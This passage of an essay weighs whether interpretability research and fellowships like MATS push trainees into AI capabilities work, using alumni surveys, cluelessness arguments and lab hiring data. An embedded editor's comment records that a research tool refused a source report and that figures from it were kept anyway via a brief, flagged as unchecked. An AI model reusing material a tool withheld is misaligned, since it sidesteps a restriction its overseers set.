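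This reply works against moving people from interpretability to other ways of aligning models, but not against moving them to regulation or tests for dangerous abilities, both of which Segerie suggested. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports a concern that much interpretability research has had little practical impact, which also makes those moves look better. Ngo would answer that nobody can judge basic research by its practical impact, any more than Galileo could have justified astronomy by its uses. He thinks alignment researchers too often reason backwards from the outcome they want instead of looking for lines of research that give useful feedback. But Ngo was also the commenter who thought people were probably overweighting interpretability.

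### A community that keeps its findings to itself

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, supports interpretability and considers it some of the best research that many people can do step by step. But he thinks that if it succeeds enough to matter, it will lead to serious capabilities improvements before it makes AI safe. If he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community whose members share findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. They would also promise not to use the findings to advance capabilities until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use them wisely.

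He didn't ask for all of this at once. In his post, he guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights, that it needed to grow, and that secrecy would hinder that growth. He wanted researchers to accept that they would eventually have to keep their work private. He also thought it was far more important for people doing openly capabilities-focused research to keep their results private.

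Ruth would have found such a community hard to enter. She started by copying a published method on a small public model, and her own paper got her a job. If the methods were private, she would need a member to vouch for her before she had done anything to earn it. Murfet's colleagues and their students, who need publications for their careers, would mostly stay away. According to a comment on Transformer's article about the safety field's insularity, most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, so under the same rule they would lose much of what they now show employers.

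In return, the community could choose its members, and could at least ask a talented engineer whether she plans to leave for pretraining. Soares's proposal would give up some recruits for more trust in the rest. That trade is bad while the findings are harmless but improves as they become powerful, which supports his view that the field should close later.

Private research may be hard to organise if it is left until late. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted wanted to arrange confidentiality agreements, vetting or at least promises on honour early, because not having them could waste valuable time near the end. Payor, who also favoured private research, admitted that he mostly meant keeping work inside a single research group. For independent researchers, he imagined a website where authors choose their readers, who legally promise not to use the work for capabilities without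 permission, but he couldn't picture it working.

Nicholas Kross (2023), in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, describes another problem with a hypothetical, isolated laboratory that does only interpretability. If the laboratory shares nothing, it can't help anyone else align a model. If it shares its results with a few leading AI companies, Kross expects them to use the results to improve capabilities. If it publishes, anyone can do the same. Soares's network would be larger than one laboratory, but many of its members would work for those same companies, and an Anthropic employee's promise not to use a finding for capabilities wouldn't bind Anthropic.

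Secrecy would also slow interpretability research. The forum user 1a3orn argued that people underestimate this slowdown because they picture interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is more like building software, it improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further along in exchange for tools that let everyone easily look inside their models. Payor doubted the benefit, since someone could build a powerful AI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the whole.

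A simpler way to avoid dangerous publications is to choose different research. Nanda and Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing. Choosing different research would keep the field open to newcomers, but it assumes that researchers can recognise the danger in advance. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post doubted this, expecting nearly every deep insight into networks to help both alignment and capabilities. The commenter thought people would often learn which it had helped more only years after publication.

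### If few trainees leave safety

Evidence that few interpretability trainees leave safety for capabilities work would seriously weaken only Habryka's argument about skills, because engineering skills don't help capabilities work if the people who have them stay out of it. Part of his argument would survive, since people can drift towards commercial work while still on a safety team, and others may learn interpretability and go straight into capabilities.

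The argument from displacement would still fully hold, and could get stronger. If Ruth would otherwise have worked on a neglected safety problem, then the longer she stays in interpretability, the more time she spends away from that problem. Payor's argument would also hold, because it is about what the people who stay choose to study and what outsiders do after reading their papers.

Soares's case for secrecy would also still hold, because a published finding can reach a pretraining group even if no researcher moves there. His community would be easier to run if few members left, because those who leave take what they know with them, and a promise not to use it is hard to enforce once they work for someone else.

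## The case that indirect effects should not decide the matter

Someone can accept that interpretability changes who works on safety and who works on capabilities, and still think these changes shouldn't decide whether to support it. Nanda took roughly this view in Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 discussion of publishing. He worried about direct effects, such as a finding that gives capabilities researchers a usable idea. But he thought that worrying about indirect acceleration, through field-building or basic insights that others later build on, was "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile".

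He often saw newcomers without a mentor become very stressed about such effects, and he considered that stress unproductive. He wanted established researchers to think mainly about which research to do. They could ask, for example, whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. Ruth can try to answer that question about her own project before she starts, and pick another project if she dislikes the answer.

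The risk of paralysis is a good reason for Ruth not to attempt the larger estimate, but it isn't evidence about what the result would be. Someone at a foundation could spend a month on it without interrupting any experiments.

Another contributor, who gave his name only as Richard, thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was clearly good. He considered the danger so small that he assumed objectors were mostly following a moral rule, such as "never help capabilities", rather than predicting bad consequences. He was sceptical of new rules for decisions this complex, and thought even people who wanted rules had bigger priorities, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI laboratories.

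This doesn't describe all the objectors. One commenter did consider consequences, guessing that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, and so change the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. That guess may be badly wrong. Also, Richard was talking only about publishing, so someone could agree with him and still be unsure whether to train another hundred interpretability researchers.

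### Small, cancelling or unknowable

People give three reasons for ignoring second-order effects, often without separating them: the effects are small, they cancel out, or nobody can know them. The third reason contradicts the other two, because knowing that effects are small or cancel out means knowing something about them.

Showing that the effects are small requires knowing how many people interpretability moves and how much each of them matters. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one person doubted that even the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom several deep-learning researchers had named as an influence, explained more than 1% of the variation in capabilities, or perhaps even 0.1%. Someone replied that almost no individual explains 0.1%. By that standard, each person's influence is negligible, even among the people who together built the field. The first commenter agreed that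 norms covering many people could matter a good deal.

The size of the direct effects also matters, because a small indirect effect could easily outweigh a small direct one. If former interpretability researchers made up only 0.2% of everyone in capabilities work, they might still do more harm than interpretability's findings had done good. Nanda himself thought in 2023 that interpretability had so far had little impact on either capabilities or alignment, because researchers weren't very good at it yet.

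Averages can mislead here too. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a few findings have most of the impact, so someone who publishes five minor results without causing harm shouldn't conclude that a major one would be harmless. The same may be true of people. The impact of nine alumni who do routine work in a pretraining group is poor evidence of the impact of a tenth who redesigns the training process.

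Some people would reject the claim that indirect effects are small. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* describes a working model in which unintended capabilities gains come largely from second- and third-order effects. In this model, people see promise, invest more money and found companies, and the competition then pushes everyone to improve their models. In *Cluelessness*, a philosophy paper about acting without knowing the long-run consequences, Greaves rejects the idea that effects fade like ripples on a pond. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and those children's lives matter far more than the crossing did.

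Greaves also rejects the idea that a large number of good and bad effects will nearly cancel. Suppose each interpretability trainee is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, independently of the others. With 100 trainees, the total will on average be about 8 units from zero, and with 10,000 trainees about 80. The total tends to move further from zero as the number of trainees grows, even though the average per trainee gets closer to zero.

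Before anyone knows how these trainees will turn out, though, the expected total is exactly zero, and Greaves thinks that is enough to decide on. Helping the old lady across the road might lead, through some chain of accidents, to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her at the kerb. For every such story about helping her, there is an equally plausible one about not helping, so someone deciding whether to help can ignore the possible dictator.

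Interpretability's effects on people don't have this symmetry. A year of interpretability is more likely to make Ruth better at machine-learning engineering than worse. The reasons to expect a benefit (she found a way into safety work) and the reasons to expect harm (a pretraining group now wants to hire her) are different in kind and may not be equally strong. Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect an option's unforeseeable effects to be systematically better than the alternative's, reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes, which would make it even harder to assume that effects cancel.

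Measurements would have to be very precise to show that the benefits and harms cancel. If each is estimated at 50 units, give or take 10, the net effect could be anywhere from −20 to +20. That range is too wide to be much help if interpretability's direct effects are worth 5 units.

To show that the indirect effects are unknowable, someone would have to argue that no evidence people could realistically collect would show whether they are good or bad on balance, not just that nobody has looked. The hardest thing to learn is probably how many added capabilities researchers it takes to cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher, and a larger survey of alumni wouldn't answer that. Nanda's claim is milder, since he mainly thought that trying to find out wasn't worthwhile.

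Direct effects can also be hard to predict. Greaves separates effects that people can foresee from those they can't, and notes that the foreseeable ones needn't be direct. Ruth's move to pretraining is a second-order effect that anyone could look up. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough on superposition, the way networks seem to pack several concepts into the same neurons, might greatly improve researchers' understanding of language models or lead to much cheaper models. Either would be a direct effect, but they couldn't say in advance which would happen. Someone who leaves out effects because they are hard to predict should also leave out some direct effects and keep some second-order ones.

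### Whether leaving a term out sets it to zero

The main objection to ignoring second-order effects is that leaving talent flows out of the total gives the same answer as estimating their effect at zero. Anyone who leaves them out has therefore made an estimate without defending it.

Greaves gives the example of charity evaluators who rank the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, very highly. Their standard calculation counts only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But saving those children also changes the size of the population. That change may matter more in total, and there are reasonable arguments that it is good and that it is bad. The ranking is reliable only if the omitted effects wouldn't reverse it. Sinden (2019) opens *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* with a similar warning about regulation, that cost–benefit analysis "can even be misleading"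 when important effects have no monetary value.

The usual reply is that if we don't know whether indirect effects are good or bad, including them adds uncertainty without helping anyone decide what to do. Suppose Ruth thinks the direct effects of her work are worth 20 units, and the indirect effects anywhere from −50 to +50. Including the indirect effects changes her estimate from 20 to somewhere between −30 and 70. If she thinks each harmful value is exactly as likely as the matching beneficial one, the expected total is still 20.

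I think this reply is right if Ruth has a reason for treating harm and benefit as equally likely, because she can then defend a best guess of zero. But not knowing the sign doesn't by itself make zero the best guess. The variance is also useful to anyone who can collect more evidence, because a wide range shows where more evidence would be most valuable.

Some philosophers want to defend leaving such terms out even without a best guess. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory in which people base decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. In its example, a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation is worth 10 units to a child it saves, and a donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is worth 1 unit to a sick child who gets a wish. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. If the wish leaves the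 chance of depletion at 30%, its total expected value is 6. If saving lives could put that chance anywhere from 30% to 80%, the malaria donation's total expected value could be anywhere from 15 down to −60. Counting future generations therefore makes an easy choice unclear. The theory would set those generations aside and recommend the malaria donation.

This less clearly helps someone who wants to ignore interpretability's second-order effects. Kollin and colleagues set aside beneficiaries, not types of effect. That works in the malaria example because the child and the future generations are different people. But interpretability's findings and its trainees mostly affect the same people, everyone who will live with very capable AI. If Ruth set aside everyone for whom the second-order effects made the answer unclear, she would probably also set aside the people her findings help.

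### When omission is harmless

Leaving out second-order effects is harmless if no plausible value for them would reverse the conclusion from the direct effects alone, and misleading if some plausible value would. Greaves calls the corresponding condition "non-reversal". Suppose again that the direct effects are worth 20 units:

| Plausible second-order effects | Plausible total | Could omitting them give the wrong sign? |
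|---|---|---|
| −5 to +10 | +15 to +30 | No |
| −5 to +500 | +15 to +520 | No |
| −30 to −25 | −10 to −5 | Yes, certainly |
| −50 to +50 | −30 to +70 | Yes |

Whether anyone knows the sign of the second-order effects is the wrong test, because the sign is unknown in the first row, where it doesn't matter, and known in the third row, where it matters a great deal.

In the second row, interpretability has a positive net impact with or without indirect effects. Omitting them could still mislead a funder who is comparing interpretability with evaluation research and wants to know whether it is worth 15 units or 520.

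People will disagree about which values are plausible, and a determined critic can always widen the range until it includes a reversal. One way to make the disagreement more productive is to first work out the value an input would need to have for the recommendation to change. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value*, which uses earlier editions of the British government's guide to appraising proposals, calls this a switching value. The current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), has a section on switching values. In the malaria example, the bed nets stop being the better choice when the chance of depletion passes 36%, so a donor only has to know whether the chance is above 36%.

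For interpretability, someone could estimate how many extra capabilities researchers it would take to cancel the direct benefit, then check whether alumni data make that number plausible. The number would be much smaller if the direct benefit were worth 2 units instead of 20. The third view is therefore most convincing to people who already expect interpretability's findings to do a lot for safety.

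### Choosing a project and funding a programme

If Ruth is choosing between two interpretability projects, she can usually ignore indirect effects because both would teach her similar skills and introduce her to similar people. Greaves points out that comparing two options requires estimating only the *difference* between them, which is far easier than estimating the full consequences of each. The exception is a project that would especially impress a pretraining group, but Ruth could probably identify many of those by asking Nanda's question about directly helping capabilities researchers.

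This shortcut is less useful if she is choosing between interpretability and evaluation, because the two may lead to different careers. But she knows something about herself that she couldn't learn from a survey of alumni, such as whether a pretraining job would tempt her, and she can use that instead of the average.

A funder deciding whether to train 20 people or 100 is in a different position. The programme mainly produces trained people, so an estimate that counted only their first papers could leave out most of the programme's value.

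The size of the programme doesn't by itself make second-order effects more important relative to direct ones. Training five times as many people roughly multiplies both by five. But a larger programme justifies spending more to study second-order effects, because a survey of alumni costs about the same whether it informs a decision about 20 places or 100. The funder can also use the results again next year. A commenter on a forum summary of *Bracketing Cluelessness* worried that people who set aside an uncertain subject may never learn about it. Failing to learn is a serious problem for a funder who makes the same decision every year, but a much smaller one for Ruth, who may make hers once.

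Some researchers make both kinds of decision. Nanda does his own research and mentors through MATS, and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours credited him with helping the field grow. His advice seems right for choosing his next experiment, but when he decides how many people to train, he has the same reasons as a funder to ask where they will go afterwards.

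## Where interpretability and safety trainees go, and where they would have gone

A funder deciding how many people to train would want to know what earlier trainees did next. The most detailed figures come from fellowships that cover AI safety as a whole, particularly MATS. Interpretability is only part of what these fellowships teach, so the figures give only a rough idea of how often someone like Ruth ends up in pretraining.

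### An early survey and the people who did not answer it

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni who had taken part up to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment work and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. MATS had first reported the capabilities share as 7%, and the corrected figure leaves out some late responses. The capabilities jobs that alumni described included pretraining at Anthropic, the kind of job Ruth eventually took.

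One in 72 sounds reassuring, but the 72 were only 46% of the alumni. That makes about 157 alumni in total, of whom about 85 didn't answer. The overall share depends almost entirely on what those 85 were doing:

| Share of the 85 non-respondents in capabilities work | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 25% | 14% |
| All | 55% |

The last row is implausible, but the second is quite plausible, and it is more than four times the published figure. Someone who has left safety for a pretraining group has less reason to fill in a safety fellowship's questionnaire, and may find it awkward. Busy safety researchers ignore questionnaires too, so the true share could also be close to 1%.

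Looking up a random sample of the 85 would narrow the range with little effort, because most people's employers are easy to find online. If a sample of 20 included nobody in capabilities work, then, with 95% confidence, no more than about 10 of the 85 were in capabilities work, and the overall share was at most about 7%.

A smaller follow-up also has many missing responses. In 2024, 36 MATS scholars stayed on for a four-month extension, and about five months after it ended, 18 of them answered questions about their work. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. One of the 18 had a technical job at a frontier laboratory that wasn't on safety. Because half the group didn't respond, the share of all 36 scholars in jobs like that one could be anywhere from 3% to 53%.

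The follow-up is more useful as evidence of why people stayed out of the laboratories. Most of the scholars had hoped to join one, probably often to work on safety, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. Scholars worried that top laboratories wanted three to five years of engineering experience. Some of them will have that experience by 2028 and may then get offers they didn't get in 2024. A low share of trainees in capabilities work soon after a fellowship is therefore weak evidence that they would turn such jobs down.

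### Newer and larger counts

In early 2026 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said that 80% of the programme's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety (interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). He added that some of that 80% were independent researchers living on grants, which most people wouldn't call a permanent job.

It is also unclear which alumni the 80% covers. MATS applies it to alumni in general in one advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, but only to those who graduated before 2025 in another notice. The difference matters because the programme has grown so fast that recent fellows make up much of the total. Still, MATS seems to have settled on about four in five as the share of alumni who work on safety.

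The remaining fifth of the alumni could be anywhere. A hand count of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, found about 4.5% (around 30 people) at frontier laboratories outside the explicit safety teams. The count relied partly on AI tools and partly on quick personal judgement, without a formal definition of safety work. A commenter from MATS, citing its long-run career data, said that alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1, but gave no headcounts.

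If 80% of alumni work on safety, a ratio of 8 to 1 implies that 10% work on capabilities. This is more than double the hand count's 4.5%, but the two figures may not conflict. About a third of the 647 people counted came from policy or journalism programmes, and few of them could get a job in pretraining. If none of them worked on capabilities, the share among the rest was nearly 7%. The hand count also covered only frontier laboratories, so it would have missed capabilities work at startups and universities. A reasonable guess is that 5% to 10% of technical trainees now work on capabilities.

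Even a perfect count would miss people who haven't moved yet. Ruth spent two years on a safety team before joining the pretraining group, so anyone who looked her up during those two years would have recorded a success. This matters a lot for a young and growing programme, because most of its alumni are recent. Kidd said that MATS had doubled in size every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fellowship trains 15 people in its first year, then 30, 60, 120 and 240, that all of them start in safety, and that 5% of those still in safety leave for capabilities work each year. One year after the last group finishes, about 9% of all alumni have left, compared with 23% of the first group, which finished five years ago. A funder who took 9% as the share who ever leave would greatly underestimate it, since 23% leave in the first five years alone.

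The remedy is to report each year's trainees separately and follow them for several years. An analysis that appears to come from MATS splits a survey from the third quarter of 2025 by cohort, but each group has only 4 to 20 people. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were also the most likely to reply. Its tables show at least 83% of every cohort at AI safety organisations, but the figure in its summary is "50–80%+". Until someone explains the mismatch, the survey adds little to the 80% figure.

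### No separate figures for interpretability

None of these counts covers interpretability trainees alone. According to Kidd, research in the programme then running was 27% evaluation, 26% interpretability and 18% oversight and control, with the rest divided between governance, security and the study of AI agents. But neither MATS's published job figures nor the hand count separates trainees by these areas.

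The overall figures therefore only loosely limit the share of interpretability trainees who do capabilities work. Among 1,000 alumni with the same mix, 260 would have studied interpretability. If 4.5% of the 1,000 do capabilities work, that is 45 people. Anywhere from none to all of them might have studied interpretability, so the share of interpretability trainees doing capabilities work could be anywhere from 0% to 17%. If the overall share is 10%, the upper limit rises to 38%.

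Habryka's argument about skills suggests that interpretability's share should be above average, because the work teaches people to run and debug models. It should certainly be higher than the share for governance. It is much less obvious that it is higher than the shares for evaluation and control, since people in those areas also spend their days writing code that runs models. If the three shares are similar, Habryka's argument would apply to training safety engineers in general, not to interpretability in particular.

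Future figures may be no more helpful, because MATS has replaced its research tracks with broader ones and interpretability now has no track of its own. Anyone at MATS could still use mentors' names to identify the fellows who studied interpretability, since those who worked with Nanda or with Lee Sharkey of Goodfire almost certainly did.

A larger gap in the fellowship figures is that they omit everyone who learned interpretability without a fellowship, and no programme keeps a list of these people. MATS looks for applicants who worry about catastrophic risk, which presumably makes its alumni less likely to leave for capabilities work. Doctoral students who chose interpretability because it was interesting weren't selected for that concern. Murfet expected the academics he recruited to drift towards dual-use topics, but the fellowship figures can't show whether he was right.

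### Who counts as a capabilities researcher

Counting the people who move into capabilities work also requires deciding which jobs count. Jobs at laboratories are the hard ones to classify, and titles don't help much. Two of the people interviewed for Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) are "members of technical staff", one at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and the other working on alignment at OpenAI. Many laboratories give the same title to people who work on pretraining.

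Most counts classify people by team, so everyone on a safety team counts as a safety researcher. This is simple, but a safety team can produce work whose main effect is to improve the product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people want. It also made models useful enough to sell, and Kidd thinks it helped start the boom that followed ChatGPT. He says that "all safety work is capabilities work", and is undecided whether RLHF was one of the cases where safety research sped up capabilities unnecessarily.

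If he means that almost any safety work could help capabilities a little, he is probably right, but a count that took this literally would classify nobody as a safety researcher. The definitions this discussion started from classify people by their main aim, which keeps safety and capabilities work separate. But nobody can look up a person's main aim. A safety researcher who gradually starts choosing projects for their commercial value keeps the same title and team.

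The opposite mistake is also possible. The hand count's 4.5% covers people at frontier laboratories who aren't on safety teams, but they may work on security, policy or a customer product rather than pretraining. Someone who protects a model from theft may do more for safety than some members of the safety team.

The choice of rule can change the result more than any plausible error in the counting. Suppose that out of 100 alumni, 60 do safety work outside the laboratories, 20 are on laboratory safety teams, 5 have other laboratory jobs and 15 have left AI:

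| Rule | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by team | 80 | 5 | 16 to 1 |
| Move a quarter of the safety-team members to capabilities | 75 | 10 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Count everyone at a laboratory as capabilities | 60 | 25 | 2.4 to 1 |

A critic and a supporter could agree about where all 100 people work and still, by using different rules, report ratios that differ by a factor of nearly seven. The last rule is too harsh for anyone who thinks safety teams do some good. A ratio of 8 to 1 means little unless readers know which rule was used, so it would be better to publish the raw categories (laboratory safety team, other laboratory research, laboratory security and so on) and let readers apply their own.

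### What MATS thinks its scholars would have done

Suppose that 8% of technical trainees now work on capabilities. That would be bad if the trainees would otherwise have become physicists, but good if a third of all the trainees would have worked on capabilities without the training.

In 2023, critics complained that programmes like MATS were bringing people into AI who would otherwise have stayed out. MATS replied that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning regardless. The typical scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors mostly chose people already involved in AI.

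This reply works well for the machine-learning students but less well for the physicists and mathematicians, many of whom had other careers open to them. It is also about AI work in general, and some of that work does little to bring powerful AI closer. For example, a student might otherwise have spent ten years improving a shop's recommendation system. If MATS moves that student to a safety team and the student later leaves to work on pretraining, capabilities work has gained someone.

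In the same post, MATS made a second point that is in tension with the first. It advertised mainly through AI safety channels, its application required serious engagement with safety questions, and its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. It also paid much less than an industry internship, which it described as a deliberate barrier. This makes it less likely that scholars came for the career benefits. But people who already care about safety and accept lower pay to work on it might well have found another way into the field without MATS.

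The first point applies to scholars who would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, and the second to those who would otherwise have done other safety work. MATS can claim both points, but not for the same scholar.

The 2023 description may also be out of date. Kidd said in 2026 that about 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree, twice the earlier share of undergraduates, and that about 15% already had a doctorate. The median fellow was 27. A second-year undergraduate's future is much harder to guess than a final-year doctoral student's, so MATS's argument about where its scholars were heading now applies to fewer of them.

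### What people credit for their careers

Another approach is to ask people what changed their careers. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, did this in 2020 and 2023. The 2023 survey asked people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, including AI, to list the four most important influences on their careers without prompting. Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's grants for training and recruitment, reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the result as "over 60%", and concludes that AI safety wouldn't have grown nearly as much without deliberate field-building.

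The detailed results are less encouraging for interpretability. Of 329 people, 82 named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours, and only 6 named MATS. Another 7 named one of two Redwood Research bootcamps, one of which, REMIX, taught mechanistic interpretability. Nothing else on the published list is about interpretability, although it is long enough to include several individual writers.

This is weak evidence against the idea that interpretability is a major way into safety. Someone who joined a university group because its members were doing interpretability would probably have named the group rather than interpretability. The survey also mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before MATS had trained many people and interpretability had become popular with students.

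Bergal also collected longer accounts from individuals, and Nanda's shows how hard it is to divide the credit. At university he was fairly sure he would go into finance, and he nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he spent a year on three AI safety internships, then joined Anthropic, where Olah mentored him and he found interpretability suited him. After that, he says, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in AI safety.

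Interpretability seems to have had an indirect effect by helping to keep Nanda in AI safety, but he was already working in the field when he discovered that he liked interpretability. His earlier influences were a novel he read at 14, a summer programme, a student group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours. If any one of these had been missing, he might have become a trader or arrived a year later.

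If each influence were credited with a whole career, 329 people who each named four influences would account for 1,316 careers. Someone estimating interpretability's impact has to ask what would have changed if only interpretability had been missing. The answers for different influences needn't add up to 100%, because some people's careers would have changed if any one of the four had been missing, while for others the remaining three would have been enough.

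The larger problem is that the survey reached only people who were working on these risks or seemed likely to, so it could capture a programme's successes but hardly any of its failures. Suppose a bootcamp moves 50 people from physics into safety and another 50 from physics into pretraining. A survey of safety researchers would include the 50 who went into safety and credit the bootcamp, but none of the others. The bootcamp would look just as good if it had sent nobody into pretraining, or 500 people.

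The respondents may also have exaggerated how much programmes influenced them. Bergal notes that some of them came through the organisations whose influence the survey was measuring, and that people may have thought of programmes funded by Coefficient Giving because Coefficient Giving was asking. Her team tries to correct for this when it uses the data. But even honest respondents can only guess how much a programme mattered. A scholar from the 2024 extension told MATS that getting hired "probably only happened because of MATS". That scholar knows how the job application went and whether the employer mentioned the fellowship, but not whether they would have been hired if MATS had turned them down.

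A common way to handle this is to apply a discount. 80,000 Hours does so for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Over 7,000 people have taken part, and almost 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This is far better than crediting BlueDot with all 1,000, but the 10% is an assumption, and at 2% the answer would be 20. The estimate also leaves out students who went on to capabilities work, some of whom BlueDot may have helped to get there. That group should be discounted too, though not necessarily at the same rate.

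### Comparing trainees with people who just missed a place

A better way to find out what trainees would have done is to look at similar applicants who were rejected. The last person a fellowship accepts is often barely better than the first person it rejects, so if applicants just above and just below the cutoff later have different careers, the fellowship is a likely cause. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would be much less useful, because the accepted applicants were stronger and would have found better jobs anyway.

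Suppose that a fellowship follows 100 people who just got in and 100 who just missed, and that five years later 80 of the first group work on safety and 5 on capabilities. Here are two possible results for the second group:

| | Safety | Capabilities | Effect of a place, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just got in | 80 | 5 | |
| Just missed, first possibility | 50 | 20 | +30 safety, −15 capabilities |
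| Just missed, second possibility | 50 | 2 | +30 safety, +3 capabilities |

In the first case, the fellowship kept people out of capabilities work, even though five of its trainees ended up there. In the second, it sent a few people into capabilities work who wouldn't otherwise have gone. The alumni data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which is true.

Groups of 100 would be large enough to show that the fellowship increased safety work, since the gain of 30 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 13, but too small to show its effect on capabilities work. In the second case, the estimate would be 3 extra capabilities researchers, plus or minus about 5, so the true effect could easily be a reduction. With 1,000 people in each group, that margin would shrink to less than 2 per 100 people. But MATS had trained only 446 people by early 2026, and most of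 them weren't close to the cut-off. Several fellowships would have to pool their records, or accept that they can measure the effect on safety work much better than the effect on capabilities work.

MATS already collects much of the data it would need to estimate where its trainees would have gone otherwise. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda's scholars took a month of remote training followed by a short research project, and MATS used the results to help decide who went on to the main programme. Those who finished the training but just missed a place would make a good comparison group, because they had shown the same interest in interpretability and completed the same project. But they had also received the month of training, so the comparison would measure only what the rest of the programme added.

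Later cohorts offer other cut-offs. According to the analysis that appears to come from MATS, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Roughly the 600 with the highest scores could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked their applicants, and about 120 people received offers. Applicants just above and below the first cut-off must have been nearly identical, but comparing them would be inefficient because few of those just above it would have gone on to get a place. If one in ten did, and the fellowship raised their chance of working on safety by 30 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only 3 points. Comparing applicants who were close together in a mentor's ranking is more promising, because the lowest-ranked person to receive an offer got a place and the first person on the waiting list usually didn't.

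Some near misses apply again and get in, and others join one of the many similar programmes, of which Kidd named about eight in the interview. If most rejected applicants find equivalent training elsewhere, their careers will be similar to those of accepted applicants, and MATS will look as if it made little difference. That conclusion would be correct for someone deciding whether to expand MATS by ten places, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to fund this kind of training at all.

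The most useful comparison for isolating the effect of interpretability would be between applicants who tried for both an interpretability mentor and an evaluation mentor and narrowly got one instead of the other. Both groups would have had the same stipend and the same fellowship on their CVs. If the interpretability group moved into pretraining more often, Habryka would have the evidence that his argument lacks. If both groups moved at the same rate, the choice between the two subjects could depend on which does more for safety. There may be only a few such applicants in each cohort, so the comparison would take years.

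MATS seems to want answers of this kind. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to build a reliable record of what its fellows go on to do. In the advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS admits that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". It wants the analyst to assess counterfactual impact rather than raw counts of outcomes, including how much difference one more fellow makes. The analyst would also consolidate old data from the selection of fellows, including data on applicants who narrowly missed a place.

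<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher's note on S1 says the tool refused that report as "not to be used" and said not to look for it elsewhere. That reads as covering the report itself, not one address, so nothing here comes from the S1 page. The 2024 survey figures, including the pretraining job at Anthropic, come only from the section brief and are unchecked. They are confined to the first four paragraphs and the table under "An early survey and the people who did not answer it", plus the 20-person example after them; strike these if the refusal covers the figures too. -->

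## How interpretability shapes hiring at laboratories and new companies

Interpretability can change a laboratory's staff in three ways. The laboratory can hire people onto an interpretability team. Employees can later transfer between that team and the rest of the company. And a respected safety team can make it easier for the company to recruit, even for jobs unrelated to safety.

### Hiring onto interpretability teams

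Employers don't publish full lists of the people they hired, with their previous jobs and the offers they turned down, so the evidence on hiring is limited. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the company's interpretability team had 17 members in April 2024, out of perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. The team had hired ten people during 2023 and expected to keep growing into 2025. Wiblin's figure of hundreds of researchers, given at 80,000 Hours, presumably includes many students and academics without a full-time job in the subject. With about a third of the full-time jobs, Anthropic had a lot of influence over who could make a living from interpretability.

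Anthropic's interpretability team has kept hiring. According to *Research Manager, Interpretability* (April 2026), a job advertisement, the company had no management jobs open but was adding engineers and scientists. Its other advertisements seek people who already do research (*Research Scientist, Interpretability*), experienced programmers (*Research Engineer, Interpretability*), and people who run large computer systems (*Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*). *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied* advertised a job at Google DeepMind in a new group that would apply interpretability methods to the company's products. The group would start with the new hire and one researcher, Arthur Conmy.

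| Job | Main experience wanted | Interpretability experience |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research scientist | A strong research record in any field | Some |
| Anthropic research engineer | 5 to 10 or more years of building software, and some AI research | Not required |
| Anthropic infrastructure engineer | Running secure, large-scale systems | Not required, nor any research |
| Google DeepMind applied interpretability | Machine-learning engineering | Some hands-on work with language models |

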